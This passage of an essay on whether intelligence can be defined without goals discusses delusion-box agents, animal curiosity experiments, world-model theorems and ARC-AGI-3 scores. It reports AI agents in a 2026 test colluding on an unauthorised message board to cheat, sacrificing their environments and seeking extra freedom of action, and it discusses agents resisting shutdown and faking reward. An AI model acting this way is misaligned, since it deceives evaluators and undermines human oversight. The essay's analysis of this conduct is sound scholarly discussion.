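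Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents care only about "some inner value" and not about their environment. Knowledge is also an inner value, but the agent can get it only from its environment.

Human curiosity may be easier to fool than the knowledge-seeker's. Mishra warned that a person who badly wants an answer may settle for the first one that relieves the discomfort of not knowing. The knowledge-seeker feels no such discomfort, and its formula depends on how much the evidence has ruled out, which wishful thinking doesn't change.

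Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments by Ring and Orseau "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau call them statements and arguments rather than theorems. For example, their knowledge-seeker argument is about an agent that already knows which world it is in. They expect, but do not prove, that an agent that is still learning will behave the same way.

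Hibbard describes another way to resist the box. He wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness by his mental model of the world, not by what he can see at that moment, so a film of contented dogs wouldn't satisfy him. An agent could do the same if its designers defined its goal in terms of a model it learns from its observations and actions. The model would include the fact that the agent programmed the box, so the agent wouldn't treat what the box shows as evidence about the dogs. Hibbard supports this with two worked examples, not a general proof. The approach also requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has learned the model in which it must find those things.

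If Hibbard is right, the delusion box separates goals that concern only what an agent observes from goals that concern how things really are. Curiosity belongs to the second group, but so does wanting your dogs to be well, which would mean the box doesn't separate curiosity from goals in general.

### Agents that can die

So far, nothing could harm the agents. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so that it could in effect kill the agent. They also introduced a survival agent, which scores 1 on each turn that its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

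The survival agent explores to some extent, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but in some environments it stops exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine a world in which one of two actions deletes the agent's program for a single turn and then restores it. Once the agent considers it likely enough that it is in such a world, it never takes that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even became the only way to escape some greater danger, the agent would never find out.

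Their other result is that the reward-seeker will choose the same actions as the survival agent in a simple case. In this case, the agent's program can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that does the same thing every turn and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. An intact agent can fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about the world. If it already knows its world, it will therefore get a reward of 1 on every turn, while a simpleton will get 0. The reward-seeker's reward then depends only on whether its program is intact, which is also how the survival agent measures success.

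An observer could predict everything the reward-seeker did by attributing to it the goal of survival, although its actual goal was reward. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only this restricted case, but they think real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box would behave in much the same way.

The prediction-seeker has a harder time protecting itself, because it must replace everything it sees to keep its predictions perfect, and then it can't see danger coming. If it looks at the world to protect itself, its predictions will start to go wrong. The goal-seeker has a similar problem, so it may try to make itself safe before it turns the box on, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating with whoever might harm it.

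The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, because a simpleton can't choose actions intelligently and so can't investigate anything. But it doesn't turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show why with a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever something surprises it. This agent has to be intact to be surprised, but being intact doesn't guarantee a surprise. A survival agent could meet its goal by staying in a safe, dull room, whereas this agent would have to leave to find surprises.

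They expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". Suppose, for illustration, that it could enter a room to learn 1 bit of information, with a one in ten chance that the room destroys it first.

| What it could still learn elsewhere | Expected bits if it stays out | Expected bits if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5 | 5.4 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 18.9 |

The curious agent stays out of the dangerous room when it could learn 20 bits elsewhere, because it has too much to lose, but it takes the risk when it could learn only 5. The survival agent would stay out in both cases, unless it expected to find something in the room that would save it from a greater danger later.

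Even a reward-seeking agent doesn't automatically try to survive. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an agent that knows its environment and assigns death a value of 0. They prove that it avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they always are. For example, an agent that expects ten more turns at 0.3 each gets 3 by living and 0 by dying. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living gives −7 and dying still gives 0. The subtraction leaves the differences in reward between states of the world unchanged, but the agent now prefers death to staying alive.

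Curiosity is more consistent in this respect, because expected information gain is never negative. If death counted as 0, an agent that valued information gain would never do better by dying. But once it had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to avoid death.

### Animals that pay for useless information

Ring and Orseau define their agents as curious or survival-directed, but experimenters have to infer a real animal's motive from its behaviour.

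Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tried to separate learning from reward in 1930. Once a day, they put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found none until the eleventh day. Without food, the third group kept wandering into dead ends and improved only slowly. But soon after their first meal in the maze, they made about as few mistakes as the rats that had always been fed there. They had apparently been learning the layout for ten days without showing it.

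The rats didn't need food to learn, but the experiment doesn't show why they learned. They had little else to do in the maze, and being lifted out at the end may itself have been a reward. A survival-directed agent would also want a map of its surroundings, and the rats' map did eventually lead them to food. A stricter test would be whether an animal gives something up to get information that can't help it.

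In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran the first part of this test with two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later received a large or small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whatever it chose. One colour led to a symbol that revealed which drink was coming, and the other to a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost always.

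Knowing what was coming might have helped the monkeys get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version, in which the monkeys always saw an informative symbol well before the water arrived and could only choose whether to find out immediately or slightly later. They still chose to find out immediately, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

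A later experiment measured how much reward monkeys would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. They preferred the gamble that revealed its result at once, even when it offered up to 25% less to drink. The University of Rochester compares this to choosing between a scratch card and a lottery drawn after the evening news, where the winnings arrive at the same time either way.

Mice will also give up water for information. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) let thirsty mice choose between two ports, each of which gave water on a quarter of trials. Smells at one port revealed in advance whether water was coming, while smells at the other did not. The mice chose the informative port 68% of the time. The researchers then varied the amount of water at that port and calculated that the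 mice valued the information at more than half the water they could expect from a trial.

When the mice smelled that no water was coming, they usually left the port, which was the only thing they could do with the information. Bussell and colleagues checked whether the mice that left most often also had the strongest preference for information, and found no strong link. That makes it less likely, but still possible, that the mice chose the port for the chance to leave early.

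These animals gave up something they needed, which a pure survival agent would do only if it expected to gain by it later. It is less certain that they were curious, because there are possible explanations that don't require an interest in knowledge as such. All the information concerned a drink they were about to get. Bussell and colleagues found that mice wanted the information when the drink was ten seconds away, but became indifferent when the researchers cut the delay to between one and four seconds. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* mentions that the mice may have disliked suspense, or may have enjoyed looking forward to the water once they were sure of it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka raise another possibility, that the thrill of seeing the symbol for a large drink outweighs the disappointment of seeing the other symbol.

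An experiment that used no water avoids this difficulty. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game like hide-and-seek, in which pressing either of two buttons made a puppet appear. The buttons differed in how unpredictable they made the puppet's position. The monkeys got nothing for playing, but they shifted towards the button that made the position moderately unpredictable, whether the other button made it more or less predictable. This looks more like curiosity, or at least play, because anxiety about getting a drink can't explain the monkeys' choices.

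### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

People can be curious about things that have even less to do with their welfare. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 volunteers short films of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solution. After each film, the volunteers saw a wheel of fortune, with a chance of losing that ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%, and decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might learn the secret after the experiment. If they lost, they could expect an electric shock. They had already felt a sample shock and wore the electrodes throughout.

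On other trials, the volunteers saw a picture of food they could win. The researchers had asked them not to eat for some time beforehand. A higher risk of a shock made the volunteers less willing to gamble, while greater curiosity made them more willing at the same risk. Curiosity about a trick predicted their choices about as well as desire for the food did.

Lau and colleagues also tested whether curious people gambled only because they overestimated their chances of winning. They asked another 29 volunteers to estimate their chances before deciding whether to gamble. The estimates tracked the odds shown on the wheel, and the researchers found no sign that curiosity distorted them.

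They then repeated the experiment with 61 people in brain scanners, using magic tricks for half of them and trivia questions for the rest. The striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in wanting things, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether the prize was food or an answer. In this group, desire for food affected people's choices more than curiosity did.

Curiosity can compete with hunger and with fear of pain, and may share some brain mechanisms with them. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that humans and monkeys follow very similar principles when they weigh information against other rewards. *When knowledge hurts* reports that people will accept pain for information they can't use.

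But the volunteers knew that a shock in a university laboratory would be unpleasant but not dangerous. The experiment shows that people will accept some discomfort to get an answer. We can't infer from it how many would risk their lives for one, though explorers and some scientists have done so.

### Curiosity that grows when people feed it

Hunger fades after a meal. If curiosity worked the same way, a good answer would leave a person less eager for the next one. According to one theory it does, because people seek information to return their arousal to a comfortable level. The rival prediction is that a good answer acts like a reward and strengthens the habit of asking.

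The neuroscientists Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir tested these predictions with 5,831 volunteers. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), the volunteers read questions about trivia and practical tips, such as which snack makes good kindling for a fire. They could skip each question or wait for the answer, and the researchers measured curiosity by how long they were willing to wait. People were more curious about later questions after a satisfying answer than after a disappointing one.

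The preprint *Learning Reinforces Curiosity* reports that the effect appeared only when the new question was related to what the person had just learned. This fits the loop that Ady and colleagues proposed, in which a lasting interest leads to questions whose answers strengthen that interest. It may also help explain how the schoolteacher could spend twenty years on one poem, since each small discovery about the dialect would have made the next question about it more attractive.

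The comparison is between good answers and bad ones, so part of the effect could come from bad answers discouraging people. The effect still counts against treating curiosity as a need like hunger, which a person satisfies and then forgets for a few hours. Survival needs mostly work by restoring something, such as blood sugar or body temperature, to a safe level, and curiosity doesn't seem to have such a level.

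### Why curiosity evolved and what it aims at

Someone who thinks survival explains everything could reply that animals are curious because curiosity helped their ancestors to survive. Bussell and colleagues say that if the desire to know is innate, "it must have arisen by selection to enhance survival and reproduction". An animal in the wild can usually act on what it learns about coming events, even though experimenters can make such information useless in a laboratory. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) add in *To know or not to know* that an animal can remember information that has no immediate use and draw on it later.

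The reply is plausible, though "must" is a little strong. An innate trait can be a side effect of something else that evolved, and Kidd and Hayden wrote in 2015 that the biological function of curiosity was still poorly understood. Natural selection also favours survival only so far as it helps reproduction, and many salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn.

But even if the reply is right, it explains why curiosity exists, not what a curious creature is after. Carruthers's hungry animal illustrates the same distinction, since it may aim only to eat the thing in front of it. The monkeys that gave up water to see a symbol weren't pursuing survival indirectly either, because they kept giving up water for information long after they'd had every chance to learn that it never got them more to drink.

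The computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis used simulations to show how curious behaviour can differ from survival-directed behaviour. They separated an agent's fitness, measured by how often it ate during its life, from the rewards it learned from. They then tested many reward schemes to see which produced the fittest agents.

In one simulation, the agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, which were empty for the first half of its life and contained food after that. Under the best reward schemes, the agent kept opening the empty boxes, so it was already good at opening them when the food arrived. An observer would have said that it was playing. In a later simulation, done with Jonathan Sorg, the food was a worm that appeared in a different corridor each time the agent ate. The best scheme gave a bonus for going back to places the agent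 hadn't visited recently, and agents with this bonus ate far more than agents rewarded only for eating.

A process that selects purely for eating can produce an agent that values something else. The box-opener is much like Tolman and Honzik's rats, which learned the maze before there was any food in it. The simulations are a limited model of evolution because the researchers searched for good reward schemes directly, not over generations of agents. They also decided beforehand what a scheme could reward, so the bonus for neglected places could win only because they had included it as an option.

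In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues studied which kind of curiosity would be most useful. They simulated agents exploring networks of 100 locations and gave each agent one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and a simple form of empowerment. They also tested how quickly the agents found an ordinary reward, somewhat like food.

| When the ordinary reward appears | Most useful single drive |
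|---|---|
| At the start | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, with its location announced | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, without any announcement | Novelty |

Agents driven by information gain built an accurate map, which is what an agent needs when it suddenly learns where the food is. Novelty kept agents moving around the whole network, so they were more likely to find food that appeared without warning. A mixture of the two drives did nearly as well as the best single drive in almost every case.

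Novelty was one of the best drives when the network was a single line, but one of the worst at finding every location when the network had many branches. Agents that sought empowerment explored badly in every layout. They had no control over places they didn't yet understand, so they stayed where they were, rather like Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

The simulations support the evolutionary reply by showing that the food gained through curiosity can make up for the food lost to it. They also suggest that we can't work out what animals are curious about just by asking what would have helped them, because the answer depends on the world they evolved in. However, they leave out the main risk of exploring, since none of the agents could die.

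### Whether intelligence requires life

Some people take the connection with survival much further and think that only living things can have goals. Isaac Lewis, a blogger, argued in 2013 that a system must have goals to be intelligent, and that goals of its own can come only from a process like evolution, not from an outside designer. Living systems have such goals because they copy themselves or maintain their structure in surroundings that tend to break it down. A thermostat's goal is really that of the people it keeps warm. On this view, a computer can't be intelligent until it is in some sense alive.

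Readers quickly found problems. A thermostat will heat an empty house, so it is odd to say that its ultimate goal is keeping people warm. Something other than evolution could produce intelligence, even if evolution produced all the intelligence we know of, especially now that intelligent people can design it. Others complained that "living" was no clearer than "intelligent". In 2014, Lewis withdrew the argument and said he had become too enthusiastic about evolution and self-organising systems, though he still found them an interesting way to look at the subject.

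The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a stronger case decades earlier. A stone persists without doing anything, but a living thing is always losing matter and energy, and it ceases to exist if it stops replacing them from outside. Jonas thought this is why things can matter to an organism and why it can have purposes. A homing torpedo serves a purpose, since it helps someone sink a ship, but it has no purpose of its own because nothing is at stake for it.

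The enactive school of cognitive science built on this idea. Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only because creatures like the bacterium need it to stay alive, not because of anything in its chemistry. Enactivists think that all meaning starts in this way, and that thinking grew out of it.

Jonas's argument explains well how anything first came to matter. It doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply to the first cell as much as to a person. On this argument, AlphaZero might lack a stake in its games. It has the goal of winning, in the sense used here, but it is no worse off if it loses.

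The step from life to intelligence is much weaker. Even if only living things can have goals in Jonas's full sense, the conclusion that intelligence requires life depends on the further claim that intelligence requires such goals. Hawkins and the defenders of the oracle deny that claim, and the example of bacteria can't establish it.

If every goal ultimately serves an organism's need to keep itself going, it is also hard to explain why people value answers that can't help them, or why anyone goes on hunger strike. Followers of Jonas can answer that being alive makes it possible to care about things, and that a creature that can care may come to care about something more than its own life. That seems to me the best version of the view. But on that version, a goal can be entirely real without being about survival, so it gives us no reason to think the schoolteacher's curiosity is really about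 survival.

A machine that had to find its own power, repair its own parts and avoid being scrapped might have purposes. If it did, the argument wouldn't rule out all intelligent machines, only those without such needs. If it didn't, because an engineer gave it those needs, we would have to ask why the needs natural selection gave us are any more our own.

### Staying alive in order to learn

A curious agent has to survive to keep learning, just as an agent with almost any other aim has to survive to pursue it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. Even without a built-in survival instinct, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can plan well enough to see that this would stop it from fetching the coffee.

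It is therefore risky to infer a motive from self-protection, since the knowledge-seeker, the reward-seeker and the survival agent would all run away from a fire. They differ in what they do when they are safe and in when they would accept danger, because the survival agent seeks safety for its own sake, while the others value it only for what it allows them to do next.

An agent that values survival only as a means should be willing to give it up when another means works better. This may have happened in 2026, during an OpenAI test whose tasks turned out to have no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 AI agents set up an unauthorised message board and worked together to cheat. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, found that some of the agents had sacrificed the computing environments they were running in to pass information to the others. Ajeya Cotra, one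 of the investigators, also noticed that the agents often tried to increase their knowledge and freedom of action without having a specific use in mind.

An agent can also seem curious when it is not. Like Soares's incurious planner, it may gather a great deal of knowledge only because the knowledge is useful, and it will behave differently from a curious agent only when the knowledge has no further use.

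Suppose a doctor tells the schoolteacher that she has a month to live. Nothing she learns now can help her survive, and she will have little other use for it. If she spends the month in the archive, it is because she wants to know who wrote the poem.

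## Whether a definition without goals is empty

One objection to a definition of intelligence without goals is that it is empty. The argument is that to call something intelligent is to say that it does well, which requires a standard of success, and that such a standard is a goal. Without goals, then, nobody could say that one thing is more intelligent than another. If a schoolteacher spends her last month in an archive pursuing a question, it is natural to judge her intelligence by how well she pursues it, and harder to see what there would be to judge without the question. A rock is perfect at staying where it is, so if there were no other standard to judge it by, it would count as just as intelligent as the schoolteacher.

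Even Hawkins's definition contains an idea of success. The phrase "has a model of the world" may seem only to describe a system, but a model that gets everything wrong is hardly a model. Success also seems to need a standard. This shows at most that a definition needs a test goal, meaning a standard that an examiner applies. A calculator's answer is right or wrong whether or not the calculator has goals, so the need for a standard doesn't imply that an intelligent system must have goals of its own, though people often draw that conclusion.

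Hawkins's definition can exclude the rock because the rock learns nothing, but it also needs a range of questions. A device that only predicted "the rock will be here tomorrow" would have an almost perfect log loss, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Someone has to decide which other questions count, and the goal-based definition has the same problem.

### Four goals and no winner

To exclude the rock, goal-based definitions require success at many goals. A small example shows why that isn't enough. A box shows a red light and then a green one, and the player presses a left or right button under each. A goal fixes which button earns a point under each light, so there are four possible goals. Each column of the table gives the button that earns a point under red, then the one that does under green.

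| Player's fixed policy | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on red, right on green | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right on red, left on green | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every policy is perfect for one goal, useless for the opposite goal and half right for the other two, so it averages 1 point out of 2. A player who tosses a coin gets the same average, and so does a rock resting on the left button.

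Learning doesn't raise the average score if all four goals count equally, because the result under red then gives no clue about green. Suppose the player finds out after the red light which button was worth a point. A "copier" presses left under red, then under green presses the button that was worth a point under red. A "switcher" also starts with left, but then presses the other button. Across the four goals, the copier scores 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the switcher scores 1, 2, 1 and 0, so both average 1.

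David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that all search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems, provided they don't try the same thing twice. These results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Legg and Hutter mention critics who concluded from them that universal intelligence is impossible, and reply that the theorems assume an even average, whereas their own formula gives simpler environments more weight.

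The button game illustrates this reply. The two goals that reward the same button under both lights are simpler, so suppose each counts three times as much as each of the others. The last column reverses these weights.

| | All goals equal | Same-button goals count more | Different-button goals count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Switcher | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

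Uneven weights produce a ranking, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't make the goal-based definition empty. But different weights can reverse that ranking, and the idea of achieving goals doesn't determine which weights to use.

### Weights that favour doing nothing

Legg and Hutter's measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, even though simplicity may seem a less arbitrary basis for the weights than anyone's taste. They expected the choice of language to make little difference, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a program that translates between them.

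Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language can make an enormous difference. They construct a language in which one environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero from then on. Because its program is so short, this environment counts for far more than the rest, and an agent can hardly do better than to follow the policy. The policy can be anything a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. So in some languages, an agent that does nothing, such as a rock, has almost the highest possible universal intelligence, even though the definition was meant to exclude it.

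The same trick can give AIXI a score near the minimum. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory general account of which languages are natural. One could require a short translation between the chosen language and some ordinary one, but then someone has to choose the ordinary language.

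A measure can depend on a choice without being empty. A price index depends on which goods are in the basket, and an unrepresentative basket could probably make an expensive city look cheap. Price indices are still informative because people broadly agree about what households buy. Similarly, universal intelligence ranks agents once someone has decided how much weight to give each environment. But its defenders can't dismiss a definition without held goals just because its standard comes from outside the system, since their own weights do too.

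Prediction is less sensitive than action to the choice of language. Leike and Hutter note that when an ideal predictor is given a sequence that follows a definite rule, changing the language changes the limit on its number of mistakes only by a constant. The predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, so it can recover from bad starting assumptions. But an agent that expects disaster if it moves may never move, and so never discover that it was wrong.

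Leike and Hutter suggest that an extra drive to explore, like that of a knowledge-seeking agent, can reduce this problem. But exploring this way requires the agent they discuss to take some actions that it knows are probably very dangerous. Still, curiosity can free an agent from the assumptions it started with, a role that the goal-based definition leaves out.

### A player who is told the goal

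The player in the button game has so far had to choose without knowing the goal. Suppose instead that the examiner first shows the player a card listing which button scores under each light. A player that follows the card scores 2 on all four goals, so no other player can rank above it, however the goals are weighted.

This player doesn't need any goals of its own. It could be a simple circuit with eight rules, one for each combination of card and light, that stays inactive until someone shows it a card. An observer might say its goal is to obey the card, but its score doesn't depend on whether it has that goal. We can therefore define intelligence by how well a system would do at goals an examiner might set, without requiring the system to have any goals itself. Similarly, the definition of "soluble" mentions a liquid, but salt is soluble even when it is dry.

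A critic who asked only for a standard should accept this. The rock no longer ties with the player that reads the card, because no card changes what the rock does.

One proposal measures general intelligence by how much someone would have to change a system to make it succeed at each goal. A weather vane points into the wind very well, but someone would have to rebuild it before it could do much else. A card with just 2 bits of information can pick out one goal in four, and a few words are often enough to give a person a new task. Someone still has to decide how much each goal matters and how heavily to penalise large changes, so the proposal doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights.

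The critic may object that a circuit with eight rules is plainly not intelligent. That is true, but the test is at fault, because the card lists the winning buttons and whoever wrote it has already solved the problem. Even with 20 lights, and so more than a million possible goals, a player could get full marks by reading down a list. The test becomes harder if the card gives only an outcome, such as making a bell ring twice, because the player then has to know, or find out, what the buttons do in order to choose which to press.

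Another critic might say that nothing can be intelligent unless it cares about something. That may be right, but it would mean that a definition without goals defines the wrong thing, and so fails Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use. The definition would still have content if it separated the rock from the circuit, and the circuit from the schoolteacher.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

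*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, illustrates generality with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been and plan a route around rush-hour traffic. The supplement does say, though, that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

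*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents like Beth. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its world. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state the world is in and doesn't choose at random.

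An examiner gives this agent goals such as reaching a certain state next or reaching it eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of up to n such steps, or a choice between sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, or 90% of it if δ is 0.1.

In the proof, an examiner offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The examiner asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next ten pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 6, a good agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If k is 7, it chooses "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. From the switch at 7, the examiner can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even though the agent has never stated a probability.

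An observer can repeat this for every action in every state. The error in each estimate is limited as follows:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. If P is 0.7, the limits are:

| Longest goal (n steps) | Success compared with the best possible | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | at least 90% | 0.22 |
| 101 | at least 90% | 0.07 |
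| 1,001 | at least 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | at least 10% | 0.06 |

The last row shows that an agent with very long goals must have a fairly accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can only aim at the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent could perform its task perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. The method also depends on seeing how the agent responds to different goals, so the roundworm's skill at finding food wouldn't be enough to show that it has a model of its world.

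Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a trained agent in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world because the agent did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, and shows that fewer goals are enough. For the theorem to apply, an agent that chooses partly at random must do more than half as well as the best possible agent. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the examiner's two bets, and the examiner would learn nothing about the door from its choices.

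Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's older "good regulator" theorem, from 1970, is much weaker. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way, although it is famous for supposedly proving that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. If responding to each state in a fixed way were enough to be a model, a controller that always did the same thing would count as one.

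The newer theorem connects the goal-based definition with Hawkins's. It uses only test goals, which the examiner gives to the agent, and shows that broad success at them requires the information in a world model. Hawkins's definition therefore picks out something that every broadly successful agent of this kind must have, which is a good reason not to call the definition empty.

The converse doesn't hold, because an agent with a model can still fail by planning badly, as Richens and colleagues note. The model contains the information needed to plan for any well-defined goal, but Beth might know the map by heart and still be hopeless at choosing a route. The goal-based and modelling definitions are therefore closely related but not equivalent. This fits the finding that GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but differ greatly in how well they solve problems.

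"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem shows that an observer could work out a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to make them. The theorem would also apply to an impossibly large look-up table that gave the right action for every goal. Someone who agrees with Maudlin that such a table isn't intelligent can accept the theorem and still require more for intelligence.

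### Games with a hidden aim

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games in which nobody tells the player what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to finish each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the games as a test of exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

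The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would finish every game, although many of the games were solved by six or more people.

AI systems are scored on how few moves they need. For each level they complete, the score is:

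(human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure comes from a better-than-average player among those who finished the level. If that player needed 10 moves and an AI system needed 20, the system scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much one lucky shortcut can raise the total.

When the games came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models the foundation tested, at 0.5%. Progress since then has been very fast.

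| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The September scores appear in Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what information the model keeps between moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but it needed a special set-up to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

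It is hard to know how much of the extra 30 points to credit to the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up already lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A different set-up might let a model use its abilities better, as a notebook helps a person, but it could also contain knowledge that people put there. In an early test by the foundation, a harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% without special help, which shows that a current model can often work out an unfamiliar game, including how to win it.

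The games still have test goals. Each level ends when the player meets a winning condition that the designers chose, and the instruction given to models includes "Your goal is to win." Players have to discover what winning means, but they don't decide what is worth doing. A player that ignored the level and arranged the squares in a beautiful pattern would score nothing. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a system can infer a goal, which is only part of what the schoolteacher did, since no designer had made her poem the right one to study.

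Inferring the goal is possible only because some goals are more likely than others. The designers used ideas that nearly everyone shares, for example that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue aims of their own. If every arrangement of squares were equally likely to be the winning one, the evidence on the screen would be no more useful than the red light was in the button game. People do well partly because their assumptions match the designers'.

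A player can even finish a level without knowing the goal, so finishing isn't proof that it worked the goal out. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) wrote a program that recorded the screens it had reached and systematically explored from there, without any training. On a preview version of the games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the leading language models of the time. A search like this can use many more moves than a person would, which is why the foundation's score penalises extra moves.

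### Separating goals from competence

We would therefore like to tell whether a system has a goal without relying on how well it performs. The button game shows why this is difficult. Each of the four fixed policies is perfect for one of the goals, so an observer who saw a single round could say that the player wanted exactly what it got. Richens and colleagues describe a similar problem with mathematical methods that infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices. These methods can attribute both even to an agent that acts entirely at random.

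To identify an agent's rewards fully from its behaviour, researchers generally need to observe its optimal behaviour in several environments. William James's test applies the same idea to a frog, which kept trying until it found a way round the jar.

Another approach is to judge an agent by its own beliefs. Richens and colleagues consider a version of their theorem in which the agent would do nearly as well as possible if the world were as it believes. By that standard, an agent could be highly goal-directed and always fail. Suppose the schoolteacher's neighbour is convinced that a certain bishop wrote the poem, and spends ten years working methodically through the bishop's papers. If the bishop couldn't write, the search is hopeless, but it is still clear what the neighbour is trying to do. But this version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a model of the world, so it can't show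 that an agent has one.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor suggested measuring intelligence without reference to any particular final goal, and then looking for the goals. She begins with a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Its failure to make staples would not make it unintelligent. But a machine that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples would both have reason to acquire energy and materials, which are useful for almost any purpose. Taylor therefore proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such widely useful goals.

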